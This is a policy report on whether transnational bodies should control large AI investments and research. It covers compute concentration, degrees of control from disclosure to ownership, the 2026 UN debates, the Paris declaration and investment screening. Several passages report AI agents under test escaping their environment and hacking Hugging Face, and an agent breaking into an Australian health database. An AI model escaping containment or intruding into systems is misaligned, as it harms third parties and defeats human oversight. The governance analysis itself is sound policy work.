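# External control of large AI investments and research by transnational bodies, and its risks

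## Who decides on large AI projects now, and what external control would change

External control of AI development is the power of someone outside a project to approve, limit, inspect, stop or own it. Some governments, researchers and heads of AI companies want a transnational body, an institution with authority across borders, to hold that power over the largest AI investments and research programmes. Governments debated the idea at the United Nations in September 2026. No institution holds this power worldwide today. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) observed that AI had no central authority like the World Trade Organization for trade, and none has emerged since. Companies make most decisions about their own projects, and national governments and the European Union set limits on some projects.

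Transnational bodies are either intergovernmental or supranational. In an intergovernmental body, the member states keep control of decisions and can usually refuse any they dislike. NATO, for example, decides by consensus, so a single ally's objection stops a proposal. A supranational body can bind states or firms even when they disagree. The European Union passes many of its laws by a qualified majority, and governments that voted against a law must still apply it. The EU's AI Act also applies directly to companies, including American ones, that offer their models on the European market.

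### Frontier AI and compute

The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats as the subset of general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. A general-purpose model can do many jobs, such as writing, programming and analysing images, rather than one specialised job. A model can leave the frontier without changing if competitors overtake it. Some proposals concern future superintelligence, which here means AI substantially more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. The term can be confusing because President Trump ordered US agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

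Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps in a training run. Writers on AI often confuse FLOP, which is a quantity, with FLOP per second, which is a rate. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a processor that performs one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) every second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. One such processor would need more than 300 years to reach that level, while 100,000 would need a little over a day.

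The research paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) also uses that legal threshold as one of two alternative tests for calling a model "frontier". The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP during 2025, ten times the European level, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

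### From raising the money to releasing the model

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is a useful example because it has published more about its computing capacity than its rivals have. Its executives decide how much capital to seek, and investors decide whether to supply it. In September 2026 the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Google and Meta can fund much of their AI work with income from their other businesses, so they need fewer outsiders to agree.

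Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their forecasts for the full year add up to $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Those totals include non-AI spending, such as Amazon's warehouses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI alone, across all companies, is close to $1 trillion a year.

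Much of the money goes on chips, and manufacturers cannot keep up with demand. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as the main limit on the year's expansion. This gives the firms that design and make chips a say in which AI companies grow and how fast. Governments also have a say. Since January 2026, the US Commerce Department has reviewed exports to China of certain advanced chips, up to the performance of Nvidia's H200, case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could let through as many as one million chips. A Chinese developer that wants these chips therefore depends on a decision by US officials, whereas OpenAI can arrange its purchases with its suppliers.

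OpenAI rents most of the chips it uses, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Those companies and their financiers decide whether to build a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that property developers and outside investors sometimes hold a share in these sites, and that lenders may take the chips as collateral. Local authorities and electricity companies must also agree to the building and its power supply. According to OpenAI's disclosures, the data centres it uses drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

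Once the chips are running, far fewer people decide how to use them. Managers and researchers inside the company choose which lines of research to pursue and how much compute each one gets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between research and training on one side and serving customers on the other. In 2024, most of the compute for research and training went to experiments, and less went to the final training runs, which attract most of the attention.

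Training has two main phases. In pre-training, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. It needs less compute and more human labour and, according to the report, has recently become a growing source of new capability. An American developer can start either phase when it chooses. If the model passes the EU's threshold and the company plans to sell it in Europe, EU law imposes duties on the company but does not require it to ask permission to train.

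The last decision is whether and how to release the model, and OpenAI makes it unless its home government steps in. The company chooses the date, the safeguards and the form of access. It can keep the model on its own servers or let anyone download the weights, the numerical settings that make up the trained model. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The company can also use a model internally without releasing it, and outsiders know especially little about this kind of use.

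Existing outside checks on these last stages are weak. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the US government's scheme for examining frontier models before release as voluntary, with a classified testing process. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is also voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Only people who worked for the company weighed those warnings.

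### Where the compute is

A few companies in one country hold most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of all AI compute delivered since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including Chinese-made chips. The Chinese figure is less certain because smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 equivalents. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

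Epoch AI's estimates for the five best-supplied developers show that owning chips is different from using them to build frontier models. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same work.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
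| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much to say with confidence which was ahead. All the figures will soon be out of date, because the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

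The split between owners and users of AI compute gives designers of external control a choice of whom to supervise. A body that supervised the five developers would deal with the people who make frontier models but miss most of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI thinks probably goes to other uses. Supervising the owners would cover nearly all large uses of AI compute, including the systems that pick advertisements on Facebook.

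### Five degrees of external control

A transnational body could control a project at any of the stages above. The forms of control, from weakest to strongest, are disclosure, inspection, licensing, veto and ownership.

Under disclosure, OpenAI would report information such as the size of its training runs, its test results and its accidents, but would still make all its own decisions. Companies already do part of this by custom. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated documents on how they manage the risks of their most capable models. OpenAI would lose secrecy, some of which protects valuable methods and data. Its home country would lose a head start, because a government that privately tests its own companies' models learns what they can do, for instance in cyberattacks, before its rivals do. A report to an international body could pass that knowledge to the rivals' officials.

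Reports can be false or incomplete. Inspection would let the body's staff check them by visiting a data centre, reading the records of a training run or testing the model. OpenAI would no longer choose who sees its premises and systems, and the risk of somebody copying the model would increase. The US government might object even more than the company if a commercial data centre also served its armed forces or intelligence agencies, because foreign inspectors would have a lawful reason to be inside.

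A licence requires a company to show that it meets set conditions before it proceeds, whereas under the first two degrees of control it can proceed while others observe. The company therefore loses control of its timetable. OpenAI plans to spend roughly $4 billion a month on compute in 2026, so delay could be expensive, although chips waiting for a training licence could serve customers in the meantime. Home states would no longer be free to let their companies proceed on terms they set themselves. Washington already uses this type of power when it reviews chip exports, and under an international licence it would be subject to such a power itself.

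A licence normally goes to any applicant who meets the conditions. A body with a veto could block a project that met all of them, or halt one halfway, because its members judged the project too dangerous or too advantageous to one side. Investors would have to price in that possibility from the start. Case-by-case export review comes close to a veto, since officials have discretion over the outcome. With a veto, it matters a great deal to the home state whether the body is intergovernmental or supranational. If the United States could block any decision of an intergovernmental body, it would give up very little control, and the effect on OpenAI might be slight. A supranational body could shut down an American project over the US government's objections, even if the Pentagon regarded the project as vital.

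Ownership is the most extensive form of external control, because the owner sets the research goals, hires the staff, decides on release and keeps the proceeds. If states took over an existing project, the company would lose its business or carry on as a contractor, and its home state would have to share authority over the technology with the other states. States can also start a jointly owned project without taking over an existing one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data to build their own frontier models. The members would control the AI they built but not that of existing companies such as OpenAI, which would only face a new competitor.

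### Who "we" are

People who argue for stronger control tend to write that "we" must govern AI, and soon. Simon Chesterman, a professor of law at the National University of Singapore, objects to that pronoun in his October 2026 review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, where he found it more than 400 times in some 600 pages. He objects because explaining why humanity needs global rules for AI does not explain why the people with the power to make such rules would want to.

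States and companies also hold different kinds of power. States control access to markets, the supply of advanced chips and much infrastructure, and they can coerce companies within their territory. Companies decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. They also employ experts, without whose help a regulator could barely understand what it was regulating. Chesterman concludes that the two sides have different incentives and no common plan.

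In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), Chesterman argued that the divide between public and private power in AI might matter more than those between East and West or North and South, and that AI was moving power away from governments. He cited Stanford's AI Index, which found that industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models it tracked for 2022. He also noted that Google had spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to non-defence academic AI research in 2021.

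The newer essay gives states more credit, which seems right given the compute figures. Nearly three quarters of the hardware is in one country, so that country's government can regulate most of the industry if it wishes to. Chesterman's example supports this. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced models, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. He takes this as a sign that state power is contingent. It could equally show that Washington had the power throughout and changed its mind about using it, in which case the American obstacle to external control is political will.

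Most other governments are in a different position, which the word "we" also obscures. The UN's advisory body on AI, for which Chesterman was principal researcher, found that seven states had joined all seven leading international AI initiatives and at least a hundred had joined none. Those states have no frontier developer to inspect and no national project that a foreign veto could stop. A transnational body would give them a say in decisions they now have no part in, while they would give up almost no power.

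An agreement among governments does not by itself bind companies. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to bringing their digital laws into line with international law by 2030, but the compact only "calls on" technology companies to respect international human rights and principles. To impose its decisions on a company like OpenAI, a transnational body would need the US government to enforce them under American law and the company's own engineers to show its inspectors where to look.

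## The arguments for and against moving control above states and firms

People who argue for a transnational body usually claim both that somebody outside an AI company should have power over its largest projects and that this power should sit above national governments. Several of the best-known arguments support only the first claim, because a national regulator could do the same job.

### Harm that crosses borders

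In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two months later, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australian law probably made the intrusion an offence, but the country's officials had no power over how an American company tested its agents.

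Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and firms and states can give such harms too little weight. If a project has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss to the world as a whole is 10. A firm that would bear 1% of the loss counts only 0.1 against its plans, and a state that would bear 20% counts 2.

Suppose a precaution would remove the risk entirely. The firm would pay for it voluntarily if it cost less than 0.1, and the state would require it if it cost up to 2. If it cost between 2 and 10, the world would gain from it, but neither the firm nor the state would have a reason to act. Only precautions in that range need a transnational body, since national law can handle the cheaper ones. A state that feared for its own survival might not base its decision on average losses, and could then accept precautions that cost far more than 2.

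Courts could narrow the gap between the damage a firm causes and the damage it considers in its decisions, without any new institution. A firm that had to pay for all the damage it caused, in any country, would take all of it into account. This could work for a break-in at a health database, but not for a disaster that cost more than the company owned, because the company could not pay the full amount.

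Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* for a framework centred on the United Nations, because single countries struggle to constrain AI and none can escape its effects. They cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 to over 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. The count comes from an OECD monitor that collects news reports, so it grows with press interest as well as with harm. More than 60% of the incidents concerned matters such as privacy, digital security and transparency, many of which national regulators already handle. The figures show that AI causes more problems than it used to, but they do not show that a world regulator is needed to deal with them.

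### Lost benefits and the cost of delay

Benefits also spill over to outsiders, which has the opposite effect on private decisions. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Consumers received most of the rest. A project might cost 3 to build and bring the world benefits worth 100, with the same expected loss of 10. The world would gain 87. The firm would earn 2.2, spend 3 and count 0.1 for the risk, so it would expect to lose 0.9 and decide not to build. A regulator that added to the firm's costs would make such refusals more common.

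Nordhaus's figure is an average over many industries and may not fit AI, where a few large companies could keep more of the gains. The capital spending of the biggest American companies does not suggest that the industry lacks investment. Even so, his estimate is a good reason not to judge projects by their dangers alone. Governments can also subsidise useful research while restricting dangerous research.

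Delay also postpones a project's benefits. Suppose that a safety review would halve the risk in the example, reducing the expected loss by 5, and that the project would produce benefits of 100 a year. The review would be worthwhile only if it delayed the project by less than about 18 days. If the possible loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the same review would reduce the expected loss by 500 and justify a delay of up to five years. People who disagree about delay often disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be and how likely it is, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

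The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an extreme version of this argument in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that if everyone who might ever live counts, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The conclusion changes if only people alive today count, because many of them would die before the benefits arrived.

The harm from delay also depends on how many projects have to wait. While a licensing body examined one new model, customers could use the previous version or a competitor's, so they would lose only the improvement. A worldwide halt would remove that option and hold back research that might save lives. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the UN Security Council the example of a molecular machine, announced by his company, that he said might offer a new way to edit genes (Xinhua's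 *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Delay could also make the world less safe if careful developers waited while a holdout continued.

### The race between developers

Supporters of control also argue that competition makes developers take less care than they would like. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

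Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, from 0 to 1. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

In a race where two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake a leader that chooses safety s only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking gives the follower an expected value of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader sets s to Δ/e, or to full safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

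In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is complete, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. Once enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution. Adding teams can also increase the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill.

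Their most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, because they then have more reason to cut precautions. A plan that relies on disclosure alone, such as a public register of each company's capabilities, could therefore speed up the race it was meant to calm. A licence with a minimum safety level would avoid the problem, because no team could gain by going below the minimum.

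The model makes strong assumptions: the race has one finish line, the winner takes everything, safety always slows a team down, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the teams cannot make agreements. Today's companies sell competing AI models side by side, and a customer may prefer the safer one. But the model may understate the danger by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without OpenAI having won anything. The model's percentages illustrate its logic and are not forecasts.

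Company leaders behave in some ways as the model would predict. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and to give independent evaluators complete access. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, called the fears overblown. If the leading companies want to slow down but do not, a rule for all of them could help. But most of them are American, so an American law could supply it. The case for control above states rests on the race between the United States and China, which no national law can stop.

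### Whether national law is enough

Companies also judge risks that they profit from taking. Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. This standard leaves open who decides whether the evidence is strong. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the same meeting that the companies' leaders were saying "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster (AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)).

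An outside judge could be a national government instead of a transnational body. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wants every country to license AI systems both before development and before release. Aguirre also wants executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. Countries would bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets, and would halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable versions of themselves. This plan is much stricter than anything the company leaders asked of the Security Council, and it relies entirely on national governments.

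The usual reply, that strict national rules drive projects abroad, is only partly true. A rule about selling a model applies no matter where the company trained it, so moving the data centre does not avoid it. Rules about training or internal use are easier to escape, and a small country that imposed them might lose the project and still face the risk. The United States is much less likely to lose projects this way, because nobody could quickly move the hardware that American companies have there.

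For 18 days in June 2026, US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Foreign customers lost access without their governments having any say. So the US government could already do most of what a transnational body might do to control American companies.

A national government may not want to control the risks of AI, and it may use its power over AI companies for other purposes. A government that counts only its own share of the losses will tolerate too much risk to other countries. Officials can also turn regulation against their critics. Roytburg reported that after Amodei's essay, Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", wrote that his administration had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and singled out Amodei by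 name. A transnational body would have its own political interests, but no single president could direct it as easily.

### Officials and voters

A transnational body with a sound purpose could still make poor decisions. Treaties often take years to negotiate, while the technology changes within months, and officials would have to rely on the companies' own experts. National regulators have the same problem, but a shared body would save small countries from competing for scarce specialists.

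The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the July attack on Hugging Face in detail in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Two months is quick for an international institution, but a regulator responsible for preventing such an attack would need to know about the danger beforehand. A world regulator's mistakes would also affect every country at once. As long as Europe and the United States have different rules, each can see how well the other's rules work.

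Voters cannot remove the staff of an international body that regulates AI badly, as they can a national government. If the body is supranational, a government could have to enforce a decision that it and its voters opposed. Some critics fear a global despotism, and others fear that trying to impose control could start a war.

The present arrangement is not especially democratic either, since Australians, for example, did not elect anyone who supervises OpenAI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). An intergovernmental body with national vetoes would take very little control from any country's voters, but the vetoes would also mean it could do very little about a government that refused to cooperate.

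### The United Nations debates of September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. On 21 September, just before the debate, a group of leaders that Finland and Norway had brought together published an appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

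The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that require testing before release and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

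Under the Call, states would only have to explore the idea of an institution that could, at most, inspect projects. Despite its title, the Call does not propose a body that could license, veto or own them. The vagueness of this commitment probably helped attract signatures from governments with quite different interests, though the United States and China did not sign.

On 22 September Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and said the leading countries must share information about new risks. Trump told the same assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). He said his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution".

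The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already refused UN direction of American AI policy a year earlier, as the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* recounts. In June 2026 a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity and proposed "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The American argument about lost benefits is serious, but it offers less to a country such as Australia, which bears some of the risk and has no control over the projects that create it.

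France convened the Security Council on 23 September for its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reports and secure channels for sharing news of threats. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify what models can do.

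These proposals amount to disclosure and some inspection. The company leaders told the Council that humanity might be at risk, but neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne reported that they asked for a body that could refuse them permission to train a model.

The governments at the meeting disagreed about where authority should lie. The French foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together and build a global mechanism within the UN. Miliband promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global structures. Russia's representative said that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. Russia and the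 United States took similar positions on national authority, although Russia was willing to join a Chinese-led organisation.

### China's organisation and its channel with Washington

China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). This position carries little risk for Beijing, since it can veto any substantive Security Council decision. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology. He warned against technological cliques and encouraged open-source models, which Chinese companies favour. Open models give poorer countries more independence, but they make control harder because no inspector can supervise every copy.

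China also has its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and global governance and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. The article mentions no power to inspect or license.

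Chinese President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the Global South, where many governments want access to AI at least as much as limits on it. Kazakhstan's president praised the organisation in July and signed the Call for Control in September, so a government can support both. Still, two institutions with different members could write different standards.

The US and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to a smaller arrangement. After Xi and Trump met in Washington in late September, both governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with a dialogue on AI planned for November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It gives neither government any control over the other's projects, which may be why both could accept it.

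### The Paris declaration of 9 November

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants in Paris and by video on 9 November to turn the September appeals into commitments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) initially listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. It also added verification to the list of urgent priorities.

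OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI all signed. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build models that can be shut down, including during training and internal use. All signatories agreed to work on a common evaluation framework and to publish non-sensitive findings. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and recognised the need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale harm crosses borders.

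The declaration leaves supervision to "competent national authorities", and its signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. It sets no shared limit on risk that would oblige a company to stop. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion. The declaration moves less authority above states and firms than the Call for Control might have done, but unlike the Call, it was signed by companies that build frontier models.

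### What the public wants

Polls show strong support for controlling AI but much less about who people think should do it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. In the survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84% wanted Congress to make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control, and 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. Most policy questions made respondents choose between a proposal and the strongest objection to it, so these majorities probably reflect more than a tendency to agree with pollsters.

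Those answers favour external control by American institutions. The AI Policy Institute found that Democrats were keener than Republicans on international coordination, while Republicans responded better to arguments about security. Republican support for export controls was 11 points higher. GZERO Media (2026) reports that a separate poll in several countries, by the research firm Public First, found loss of human control among the most common fears about AI, along with lost jobs and misuse. People who fear losing control of AI might still object if foreign officials could shut down a project in their own country.

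## Controlling investment: approval of capital, chips and data centres

An outside authority can intervene in an AI project before any model exists. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a sequence in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes technical capability possible, and capability may or may not produce economic gains. If the authority refuses a project at the start of this sequence, investors lose only a plan, whereas a refusal after construction leaves them with idle buildings and chips. However, officials know least about a project at the start. The same data centre can be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or select advertisements, and its owner may not yet have decided which.

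Governments already have several powers over this kind of investment. Most of them apply only when money, ownership or goods cross a border.

### Screening foreign investors

In investment screening, a government reviews foreign investments in its territory on security grounds. The US reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury. CFIUS originally reviewed deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a 2018 law added some minority stakes in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can clear a deal or attach conditions, and the president can prohibit it.

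In March 2018 President Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm for about $117 billion. US officials feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research budget and let the Chinese company Huawei take the lead in 5G mobile networks. They were judging how much a private company should spend on research, much as supporters of external control want regulators to do for AI, though these officials wanted more research rather than less. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such deals, mainly covers existing American businesses and property near sensitive sites, so a foreign investor who builds a new data centre away from those sites may not need its approval.

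China's law, as translated in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, reaches further and covers new projects as well as acquisitions. Investors must report in advance if they would gain "actual control" of a business in fields such as key technologies or important internet services. A stake below 50% counts if it gives them significant influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, runs the reviews and leads the system jointly with the Ministry of Commerce. A review's three stages can take 15, 30 and 60 working days, about five months in all, and officials can extend the last one. They can approve the investment, impose conditions and check compliance on site, or prohibit the deal and order the parties to undo it.

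The Chinese founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* points out that the deal was formally between an American buyer and a Singaporean company, outside China. On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) prohibited the deal and told the parties to cancel it, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order was a single sentence without reasons and named the Manus "project" instead of a company. Zhou infers that Beijing wanted to keep Chinese technology, data and engineers away from an American competitor. By August, Manus was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations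 after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). A government can therefore stop a deal between two foreign companies if it has enough control over the people and technology involved.

In the European Union, member states screen foreign investments. A new regulation will require all of them to cover the same minimum list of sectors from 17 January 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation*. Under the regulation, foreign investors will need prior authorisation if the target develops or researches AI, semiconductor or quantum technologies, or runs digital infrastructure that the state considers critical, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026). The first review can last up to 45 days, and a deeper investigation may follow. Governments can change the target's management structure, reduce the investor's voting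 rights or restrict its access to technology.

Germany had such powers before the new regulation. In November 2022 it stopped the chipmaker Elmos from selling a factory in Dortmund to Silex, a Swedish company with a Chinese owner. Some member states did not check purchases made through EU companies with foreign owners. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the Screening of Foreign Investments in the Union* (2026) closes that gap, but it excludes shares that investors buy purely for financial return and most reorganisations within a corporate group. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* (2026), the common list also excludes greenfield investment, meaning new construction, although a member state can choose to cover it.

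The European Commission can only give an opinion on a foreign direct investment. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) reports that the member states keep sole responsibility for the decision. They were unwilling to give this power to a common body, even though they already share a parliament, a court and a trade policy.

### Limits on investment abroad

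Some governments also restrict their own investors' activities abroad. The American programme began in January 2025 and covers investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. According to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), Americans must notify the Treasury of some investments and may not make others. Investors therefore classify their own deals, partly by how much compute the Chinese company uses to train its models, instead of waiting for a licence for each one.

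The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. That could mean the rules deter investors or that some deals go unreported, and the Treasury says it has been watching for unreported deals. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025, and the public can comment on new draft rules until 7 December 2026. None of this restricts an American who funds a data centre of any size in France, as long as no Chinese company is involved.

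China's newer regulations, in force since 1 July 2026, apply to investment in any country. *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, translates the main articles. The regulations cover loans and guarantees as well as shares, and they bar investors from transferring restricted technology by sending engineers abroad or training foreign staff. Officials can review any investment that "may affect" national security. They can order an investor to sell a prohibited holding and, if the investor refuses, impose a fine of 5–10% of the amount invested. The regulations' broad wording gives Beijing great discretion and makes its decisions hard for investors to predict.

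The EU has gone less far. In January 2025 the Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology. The request produced information but did not create a power to block investments.

### Merger review

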